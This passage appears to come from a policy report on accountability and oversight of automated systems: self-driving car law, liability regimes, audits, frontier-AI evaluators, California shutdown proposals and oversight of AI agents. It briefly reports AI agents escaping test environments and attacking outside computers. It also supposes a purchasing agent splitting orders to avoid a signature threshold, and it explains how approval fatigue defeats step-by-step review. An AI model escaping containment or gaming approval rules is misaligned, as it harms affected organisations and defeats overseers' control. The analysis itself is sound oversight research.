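In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of the driver (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Prosecutors later charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee, NHPR's *Backup driver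 of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

The case only partly fits Elish's pattern. Vasquez could have prevented the crash, and it was fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road. But Uber's managers could have made a crash less likely on every trip, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil court ruled on the company's responsibility either. If the family had sued, they could not have used the NTSB's report as evidence, because US law forbids this in claims for damages. The ban helps the agency investigate accidents without taking sides, but victims have to prove a company's failings again from other evidence.

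### The person in the driving seat under British law

The UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* in May 2024. Most of it does not apply yet, but once it does, it will deal with a case like Tempe very differently.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as automated only if it passes a self-driving test. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it, or monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs someone like Vasquez fails the test, so a manufacturer cannot use a watchful human to make up for unsafe software. The government must also issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

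Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over when asked. While the car is driving itself, that person is the "user-in-charge", provided they are in the vehicle and in a position to control it. If a user-in-charge is reading a novel on the motorway when her self-driving car changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist, Part 2 of the UK Act gives her immunity from prosecution for the way the car drove.

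In most other respects, the law still treats her as the driver. She must be fit and qualified to drive, and she commits an offence if she switches on the self-driving feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if she chooses to leave the car there. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

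The car can issue a "transition demand", which tells her to take control within a set period. The government must impose requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

1. she can perceive the demand, including if she has a disability;
2. she has enough time to prepare and take control;
3. the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
4. it alerts her again when the time is up;
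5. it deals safely with the situation if she does not respond.

If she ignores the demand, she loses her immunity when the transition period ends, unless the harm results from the car's failure to meet the last requirement. The Act does not set a minimum number of seconds, but the 1.2 seconds that Uber's design left Vasquez hardly seem enough.

The commuter also has some protection if the car hands over control at a bad moment. If she takes the wheel and then crashes because of something the car did beforehand, she commits no offence as long as she drives as well as a careful and competent driver reasonably could in that situation. The Air France pilots lacked this protection when their autopilot disconnected.

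A weak point is that, to claim immunity, the commuter normally has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence would probably be the car's data, which she may not have. The Act lets the government require companies to share data, and its non-exhaustive list of possible recipients includes public authorities, manufacturers and insurers, but not the person in the driving seat.

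### The companies responsible for the car

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. If one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, the government can order the company to prevent similar violations, fine it, or make it compensate other road users. The government can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

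The UK Parliament's Act backs this up by making it a crime to give the government false safety information or withhold required information. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

The government may require the company to nominate an individual responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, the nominee commits it too, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is also guilty.

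The Act requires the nominee's consent but does not itself require that they have any authority over the engineers. A company could nominate a compliance officer who signs off test results she cannot check, and so create a new moral crumple zone at a more senior level. The Act also creates no corporate equivalent of dangerous driving, because its offences punish companies only for hiding the truth about their cars. A company that honestly reports its cars' faults may face fines and lose its authorisation if they drive badly, but it does not face prosecution under these provisions.

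Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis, need no user-in-charge. Instead, a licensed operator must take general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey, such as a car that has stopped across a junction. The operator may employ people to watch the cars remotely, but the licensing duty falls on the company rather than on those employees. It is an offence to use a vehicle that has neither a person able to control it nor a licensed operator. If the offence causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

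The motorcyclist needs compensation, whoever is guilty. Compensation comes mainly through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). If a car covered by the Act causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The motorcyclist has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the crash, but not that its software was defective. That is much easier to prove, and the insurer has the money and expertise to pursue the manufacturer.

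### What applies in late 2026

Most of the 2024 Act still needed secondary legislation, the detailed rules made by ministers, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons reviewed it in July in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft of the statement until 9 September. Nobody can benefit from the immunity until the government authorises vehicles and brings the immunity into force. The encyclopaedia article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives late 2027 as the target for full operation.

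A few parts of the Automated Vehicles Act already apply. Since January 2026, the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Since 15 May, companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated passenger services, but Digital Policy Alert records that the civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not start with the rest of the scheme. From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" in marketing to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. This should make it harder for companies to sell a car that sounds autonomous and then blame the buyer for not supervising it.

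London's first robotaxis, from Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under the ordinary rules for private hire cars. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. Vasquez was in much the same position, though we can't infer from this how well the companies train and monitor their drivers.

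In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that driverless passenger services had not yet launched in the city. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by then. The national government issues the permits, but it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

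### A named executive

British financial regulation shows how a law can make someone with real power over an organisation responsible for its failures. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

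A firm must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally intended to make bank managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement in 2016 before regulators had used it.

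TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed badly, leaving many customers unable to access their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, one of them fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank had enough evidence that its supplier was ready to run the system. The case did not involve AI, but a benefits agency makes a similar mistake if it accepts a provider's accuracy figures without testing them.

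If the agency had such a regime, the head of claims might be the person responsible for automated refusals. She could hire more reviewers, change their targets or suspend the system, so she would have far more power to prevent harm than any caseworker. She would remain responsible even if the agency added a caseworker to approve each refusal. To show that she had taken reasonable steps, she might point to tests of how many errors her reviewers catch and how long they need for each file. But she might instead produce only policies and training certificates, so the regulator would have to know enough about oversight to distinguish such paperwork from evidence of how well the reviews work.

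The regime does much less for the victim. The regulator decides whether to act and has brought few cases against individuals, and a fine on the executive does not compensate anyone. A government that copied the regime for public agencies would need a regulator willing and able to punish senior officials.

### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a claim against the manufacturer, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

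Suppose a hospital's AI tool marks a brain scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient suffers brain damage from a bleed that both missed. To claim compensation from the tool's manufacturer, the patient must prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

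She would find this hard to prove without seeing inside the system, so the directive lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The design requirements of Article 14 of the AI Act might count as such rules once they apply to medical devices.

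Even after disclosure, the technology may be so complex that the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving her case. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. This removes one reason for adding a token overseer. But the manufacturer can still cite the radiologist's role to argue that the tool was not defective. If the instructions say that a doctor must examine every scan, it could claim that nobody was entitled to expect the tool to catch every bleed. The patient could reply that doctors predictably rely on such tools and that the manufacturer should have designed for this. Courts have to consider how people can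 reasonably be expected to use a product, so the research on automation bias would support her argument.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A woman who loses a month's benefits, or a job applicant whom a system unfairly rejects, has no claim under it for that loss alone.

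The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that could have helped some of these people. It would have made it easier to sue a company that had been at fault in developing or using AI, partly by letting courts presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. According to *Humanwashing*, citizens' groups had already objected that the proposal protected commercial secrets to the detriment of claimants and still left them with a heavy burden of proof. The proposal also excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person made the decision, which would have rewarded companies for adding a token overseer.

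A right to compensation is also worth little if the liable company cannot pay. Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies because they could not quantify the risk.

| Rule | Who answers | Do they have the power to prevent harm? | What must the victim prove? | Does a token overseer help the organisation? |
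|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law in the Tempe case | The operator | Yes, by paying attention, but not over design or staffing | Nothing, but a conviction may bring no compensation | Yes, because blame can stop with the operator |
| Britain's vehicle Acts, once fully in force | Mainly the companies behind the car; the insurer pays | Yes | That the car was driving itself and caused the accident | No, because a car that needs constant watching fails the test |
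| Senior Managers Regime | A named executive | Yes, over staffing, targets and suppliers | Nothing, but a fine does not compensate the victim | Not much, though a good paper trail may |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | Yes, over design, but less over use | Defect, harm and causation, with the help of presumptions | Not once a court finds a defect |
| Proposed AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | A provider or deployer at fault | Usually | Fault and harm, with some help on causation | Yes, if the AI only gives advice |

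### Does liability make overseers more careful?

The obvious argument for holding overseers personally liable is that people pay more attention when they have something to lose. A study published in 2000 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick offers some support. They asked people to perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid, and those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. However, the participants answered only to a researcher and faced no legal penalty, and the task was much shorter than a working day.

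Liability can also give professionals a reason to resist their employer. A doctor who could lose her licence for signing a denial without reading the file may refuse to sign fifty in ten seconds. This works best for people who are hard to replace, since a junior caseworker who refuses to meet her targets may lose her job.

The main objection is that liability can change how readily people object without making them better at spotting errors. If a new law made the benefits caseworkers personally liable for wrong refusals, they might protect themselves by objecting whenever they had moderate doubts. They could catch about 760 wrong refusals a year instead of 400, but also overturn about 2,200 correct ones instead of 450. That could be worthwhile if wrongful refusals are bad enough, but it would be a costly change of policy that nobody had openly chosen.

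Caseworkers can be just as defensive in the other direction. If they are liable for wrongful payments, they will override the system less often, and more people will wrongly lose their benefits. Making them liable for both kinds of mistake avoids this bias, but they can then reduce their risk only by judging cases better, which takes time and information that their employer controls. The threat of liability might persuade a caseworker with twenty minutes for each file to phone the claimant, but if she has one minute, it can only make her more anxious.

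Scapegoating is also a risk. An organisation that has someone to blame has less reason to fix the conditions that led to the mistake, and staff who fear punishment may hide near misses that would have revealed the problem. After the Tempe crash, a more conscientious replacement would still have sat alone for hours watching a car that usually drove itself well, with the same software and the same disabled automatic braking.

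Overseers should still be liable in some cases. A caseworker who falsely records that she has read a file, or a safety driver who watches television, could have avoided doing wrong. It is much harder to justify punishing a caseworker who read the file carefully in the time she had and still missed the error, because the agency knew, or could have found out by testing her, roughly how often that would happen.

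## Oversight by institutions

If tests show that the benefits agency's caseworkers miss 60 per cent of wrong refusals, training or blaming them will have a limited effect. Someone has to decide whether the agency should use the system at all, and caseworkers have no power to do that. Institutional oversight gives the decision to organisations that can approve, test, audit and stop the system, rather than relying on one person to check each case.

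Green (2022) makes the best-known argument for this change in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He writes about public agencies and thinks that rules requiring a human overseer can themselves do harm by making faulty systems look safe.

### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents from around the world: laws and bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on two kinds of American risk-assessment tool. He sorted them by the kind of human involvement they call for.

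Of 41 surveyed policies on human oversight of algorithms, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion and may depart from the algorithm's advice. Ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to reject the output, understand how the system works, and weigh all other relevant information.

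Green's figures don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because he found the documents through searches, academic articles and news stories. But he found no policy that required an agency to test, before launch, how well its staff worked with the algorithm.

The first flaw he identifies is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the most controversial public systems, because an official already makes the final decision. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, typically to detain people whom the tool recommends releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police officers in London who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

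Green is also doubtful about "meaningful" involvement. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. In experiments, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

This verdict now looks too broad. The law students who checked debt cases with a language model caught most of its mistakes, and Green himself cites the child-welfare study in which staff resisted many wrong scores. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a legislature cannot assume people will catch a system's errors, and the evidence supports that well.

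### How a safeguard can excuse a bad system

The second flaw follows from the first. If everyone wrongly believes that an overseer can fix a system's faults, it is easier for an agency to adopt the system and for the agency's leaders to avoid blame.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but it let judges consult the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. That condition eased the court's worries but did not make COMPAS more accurate. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and courts otherwise have no reason to use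 it.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies had given them the tool. This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, and a legal requirement for human review makes the blame easier to shift.

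Green concludes that if an agency would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is convincing when the algorithm is simply inaccurate, but less convincing when a person can learn something the system cannot, for example when a claimant explains on the phone that her employer paid her late.

He also argues that where a use of AI is itself unjust, as he thinks police facial recognition is, even perfect overseers would do harm by making it easier to defend. But someone who thinks the police may use facial recognition if it works well will see better oversight as an improvement.

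### Justification, then approval

Green's remedy puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must write a report showing that an algorithm's use is appropriate before using it in high-stakes decisions. Green would ban some uses. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is given what is at stake. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the task in question, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development.

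| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |

Adding up payslips needs little discretion, so the benefits agency could leave most of it to a well-tested system. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to quit her job takes a lot of discretion, so a caseworker should do it, with AI advice only if trials show that the advice improves caseworkers' decisions.

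If people will work with an algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on members of the public to find obvious problems cheaply, then testing the staff who would use the algorithm. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. The benefits agency would therefore have to measure its caseworkers' hit rate and false override rate before it sent out the first refusal.

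In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and seeks democratic approval. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under it, a city department that wants to use surveillance technology must publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the plan.

For state and federal agencies, he proposes something like the American notice-and-comment procedure. The agency announces its plan, invites comments and explains how it has responded to them. A court can review whether it did so properly. This is a weaker check than the one in Cambridge, because the agency still makes the final decision.

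### Cost, delay and other objections

Testing reviewers costs money. Suppose the benefits agency tests its reviewers on 400 old files, including 100 known wrong refusals. At 20 minutes a file, the reviewers need about 133 hours. If experts spend an hour on each file to establish the right answer, that adds 400 hours, for a total of about a third of one employee's year. That seems reasonable for a system that handles 100,000 claims a year. A small housing office with 200 applications would need a test of the same size, which is hard to justify. Green would apply the process only when the stakes are high enough, much as Canada's directive varies its duties by impact level. Small offices that use the same product in the same way could also share a test.

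Delay can hurt people too. If caseworkers made 2,000 mistakes a year by hand, and the system with human review would make 1,050, each six-month delay would cause 475 more mistakes. But a bad system can do far more damage than that, as Robodebt did. If officials had been required to justify Robodebt publicly before using it, they would have had to explain why they were treating average income as proof of debt.

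Frequent updates are a harder problem. A provider may change its model every few months, so an approval from 2026 is little evidence that the model in use in 2028 is acceptable, but a council cannot debate every update. One compromise would be to repeat the test after every major update and return to the council only if the results got worse or the agency wanted to use the system for a new purpose.

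Green's process also lets the agency write the justification for a system it already wants. He proposes public review as a safeguard, but few councillors can tell a well-designed experiment from a poor one, and the provider may be the best-prepared speaker at the meeting. An independent tester would probably help more than a longer consultation.

Finally, approving a system does not help a claimant whose payslip it later misreads. Green would keep individual review where evidence shows that it works. If the evidence is against routine review of every refusal, the agency can drop it, but the claimant still needs someone who can look at her case again when she objects.

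### Checking the institutions

The legal scholar Johann Laux supports much of Green's proposal but argues for distrusting the overseeing institutions too. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because distrust is built into it. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers are safeguards against incompetent or self-interested people in office. Laux wants AI oversight to have the same "institutionalised distrust".

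He proposes six principles. Justification, which is close to Green's first stage, requires whoever sets up the oversight to show that it works. Transparency means publishing how the overseers work and how well they perform, and accountability means that people can challenge their decisions through appeals or the courts. Limited competence keeps any one body from collecting too much power, so another body with similar expertise would check the benefits agency's auditor. Periodical mandates require auditors to rotate, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. Collective decisions make it harder for one careless or corrupt person to determine the result.

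These principles can conflict. An auditor who has to leave after three years takes their knowledge of the system with them. Groups can also amplify their members' errors instead of cancelling them out. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, but Laux thinks two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements.

Laux also warns that the written justifications Green proposes could create an illusion of certainty. People can agree that a death or injury is a bad outcome, but they may disagree about what makes a ranking of job applicants fair, and testing the hiring manager won't settle that disagreement. Laux draws his own principles from democratic theory and doesn't test them on a working system.

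### Five tools and what each one misses

A legislature can combine several tools, which work on different evidence and have different blind spots.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it produces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Test results and a plan for using the system | Permission, refusal or conditions | Problems that appear only in real use or after an update |
| Audit by sampling | A random selection of past cases | An estimate of how often the system and its overseers are wrong | Rare errors, and facts that never reached the file |
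| Public register | Organisations' descriptions of their systems | A list that outsiders can search | Systems nobody registered, and often how well the listed ones work |
| Incident reports | Accounts of failures from companies, staff and the public | Early warnings, and patterns across organisations | Failures that nobody notices or admits |
| Power to suspend | Evidence from the other tools | A stop to further harm | Harm already done |

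Audits by sampling can take little time. In the benefits example, 9,150 refusals go out each year after review, and 600 of them, or 6.6 per cent, are wrong. An auditor who reworked 400 at random would expect to find about 26 errors and could conclude that the true rate was probably between 4 and 9 per cent. At 20 minutes a file, the audit would take about 133 hours.

This method is less reliable for small groups. If one refused claimant in twenty works irregular hours, the sample will include only about 20 such people. Even if the system was wrong about them twice as often as average, the auditor would expect two or three errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. The auditor can fix this by drawing another 200 files from that group alone. But no sample will reveal evidence missing from the files, such as a letter from an employer that nobody told the claimant to send.

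A public register lets claimants, journalists and members of parliament find out that a system exists. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, though entries for policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. Claimants learn very little from an entry that reads "AI-assisted, with human review". Entries would be more useful if they also included the error rate from the latest audit and the share of refusals reversed on appeal.

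Incident reports work best when harm is sudden and visible. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist produces an obvious incident, but a mistaken refusal that nobody appeals looks like any other refusal. If a law relied on incident reports alone, regulators would learn about crashes but miss something like Robodebt in its early months.

The power to suspend a system makes a regulator's other tools effective, but the regulator may be afraid to use it. If it suspended the benefits system, about 8,300 claims would still arrive each month, and the agency's two reviewers could decide only about 850 of them by hand. The regulator would have to choose between letting a faulty system run and leaving thousands of people without money. To avoid this, the agency should have to show, before the system is approved, how it would manage without it.

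### Examiners inside AI companies

Companies that develop the most capable models, often called frontier developers, are harder for outsiders to check because much of the evidence, including unreleased models, is inside the company. Two companies have recently given outside evaluators internal access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

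In mid-November 2026, OpenAI described a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's staff at Anthropic resemble bank examiners more in their access than in their authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and they can only report the problems they find. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch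 to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

Laux's remedy would be to rotate the evaluators, but there may not be enough good ones. METR already works with both companies. California business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

Readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Anthropic's own proposal for legislation, which the committee quotes, would partly address this by having evaluators say publicly whether they thought the company's redactions to its risk report were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the report's main claims.

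### The White House Accord

The federal government has also chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire their auditors before those standards exist.

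A company that missed the deadline would break a public promise to the president, which could hurt a business that wants government contracts. But the Accord creates no duty that a court could enforce.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to have a licensed organisation check their compliance twice a year, with access to unredacted records. A federal body would license these organisations and could suspend them. The bill is still only a draft, and the administration has concentrated on removing regulation it considers burdensome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

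### What California law requires

California has the best-known state law on frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident.

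*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they know most about their models, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Legislators should also learn from this approach what stricter rules ought to contain.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, before the law passed the legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. A company decides what its framework demands, and SB 53 does not require it to hire anyone to check that it complies. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of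 annual revenue for a company at the threshold.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, which would require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. Auditors would get all the material they reasonably need, state officials could read the audit reports, and developers would publish summaries of them. By July, the governor had signalled that he would sign the bill.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The register must open by 1 January 2029, and from then on unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom has since told agencies to move faster. Neither law requires frontier developers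 to hire an auditor.

Business groups had earlier complained that AI auditors had no professional standards. When SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to write such standards, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry. That was a fair criticism of the bill as it stood in July, but it would apply less if the commission relied on specialist working groups, as the committee suggested.

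### A power to halt a model

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. He ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, and they published their report on 18 November.

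The report proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Developers would have to prove they could shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful models. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the shutdown power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

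None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Voluntary | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Voluntary | Agreed scope, redactions and requests for delay |
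| White House Accord | Voluntary | No legal duty to comply |
| SB 53 | Law | No compulsory audit and no shutdown power |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with the register due by 2029 | No duty on frontier developers to hire an auditor |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | The legislature has to pass them |

Some of the proposals address the weaknesses of the voluntary schemes. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences, and the report recommends that it consider assigning auditors to companies. An evaluator who did not depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for the next job would have less reason to soften criticism.

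The report would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Two days is little time to work out why a model misbehaved, so legislators might require a short warning first and a full explanation later. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that breaks into a company's database may therefore not trigger a report. In his September order, Newsom asked for a definition that would include such attacks.

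A shutdown order would work best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Even when the developer can shut a model down, doing so suddenly could cut off hospitals and public agencies that rely on it. Blocking a model before release avoids both problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in June, comparing frontier models to aircraft that must pass safety tests before they fly.

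To use an emergency power, the state also needs someone who can recognise an emergency. State officials will rarely see the first signs, but an examiner inside the company might. California would need to let examiners warn the state immediately, without getting the company's permission or waiting for it to redact a report.

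## Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as email and payment software, without a person approving each step. Overseeing an agent is harder than reviewing a benefit refusal, where a caseworker checks one decision and nothing happens to the claimant while she reads the file. Requiring approval of every step would remove most of the reason for using an agent, but if the overseer only reads a summary afterwards, the agent may already have signed a contract or sent money.

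### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent for its purchasing, and an official asks it to buy 60 laptops for no more than €50,000. The agent looks for suppliers, writes a specification, asks for bids, compares them, places an order, checks the invoice and pays. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes similar finance agents that extract data from invoices, compare the invoices with purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment.

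The purchase might take 400 actions, most of them as trivial as opening a web page. A person could check almost any of them, but only a few checks would be useful.

| Stage | Can the agency undo it? | Useful human check |
|---|---|---|
| An official gives the instruction | Yes, nothing has happened yet | Set the budget, the rules and the points where the agent must stop |
| The agent searches for suppliers | There is nothing to undo if it only reads | Look at a sample of searches afterwards |
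| It sends out the specification | Only by sending a correction | Read the specification before it goes out |
| It compares the bids | Yes, until the agency accepts one | Read the losing bids as well as the ranking |
| It places the order | Usually only at a cost | Have someone with authority to spend the money approve it |
| It matches the invoice to the order and delivery | Yes | Look only at mismatches |
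| It pays | Often not | Approve large sums, and phone the supplier if its bank details have changed |

Even a careful official can miss problems at these points. When she approves the order, she sees the bids the agent collected, but not the local firm it never contacted. Other problems don't appear in any single action. If orders above €5,000 need a signature, the agent could avoid the delay by placing eleven orders of €4,500. Each order would comply with the rule, so someone who looked at them one at a time would have no reason to object.

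### Approval fatigue

If the official spent 30 seconds approving each of the 400 actions, one purchase would take her three hours and 20 minutes. At 500 purchases a year, she would spend about 1,667 hours on approvals, almost a full-time job. She would probably speed up. At three seconds per request she would need only 167 hours, but she would no longer be reading much. People who receive too many requests start to approve them without checking, which is called approval fatigue.

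Oversight is even harder when errors are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and errors occur independently. About a third of purchases would then contain at least one error (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33), so the agency would have good reason to want oversight. But of the 200,000 requests the official receives each year, only 200 would be wrong. If she caught 40 per cent of these and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the correct ones, she would stop 80 errors and about 2,000 legitimate actions, and her colleagues would soon ask her to stop blocking requests.

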